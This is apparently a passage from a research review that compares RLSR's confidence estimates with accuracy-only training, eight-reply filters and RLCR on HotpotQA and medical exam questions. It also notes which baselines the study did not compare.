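When the models state their confidence in a single reply, RLSR is clearly the best of the three, mostly because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on questions that all three models got right and 0.52 on questions that all three got wrong. The model trained for accuracy averaged 1.00 and 0.98.

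But the bottom row shows that a model trained only for accuracy, with a filter that compares eight replies, does better than RLSR with one. When RLSR also uses eight replies, it leads by only 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 elsewhere. Those differences are too small to rely on, since raising RLSR's sampling temperature from 0 to 0.3 moved its AURC from 0.44 to about 0.48. Direct training therefore gives much of the benefit of sampling eight replies with about an eighth of the computation per question, but it doesn't beat a good filter by much when both use eight.

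RLSR's confidence also works better for ranking than as a number to show users. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.24, against 0.05 for RLCR. In a test on medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to give at least 75 per cent accuracy. RLSR answered 3.0 per cent of the questions (about 38) with 78.9 per cent accuracy, and RLCR answered 1.4 per cent (about 18) with 72.2 per cent accuracy. Those are far too few answers to show which is more reliable.

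Luo and colleagues did not compare RLSR with TruthRL, R-Tuning or a probe. The probe is the most important missing comparison because, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it matched or beat semantic entropy after accuracy training without extra replies. If it did as well on Luo and colleagues' questions, accuracy training with a probe would provide most of RLSR's benefit with similar compute per answer.
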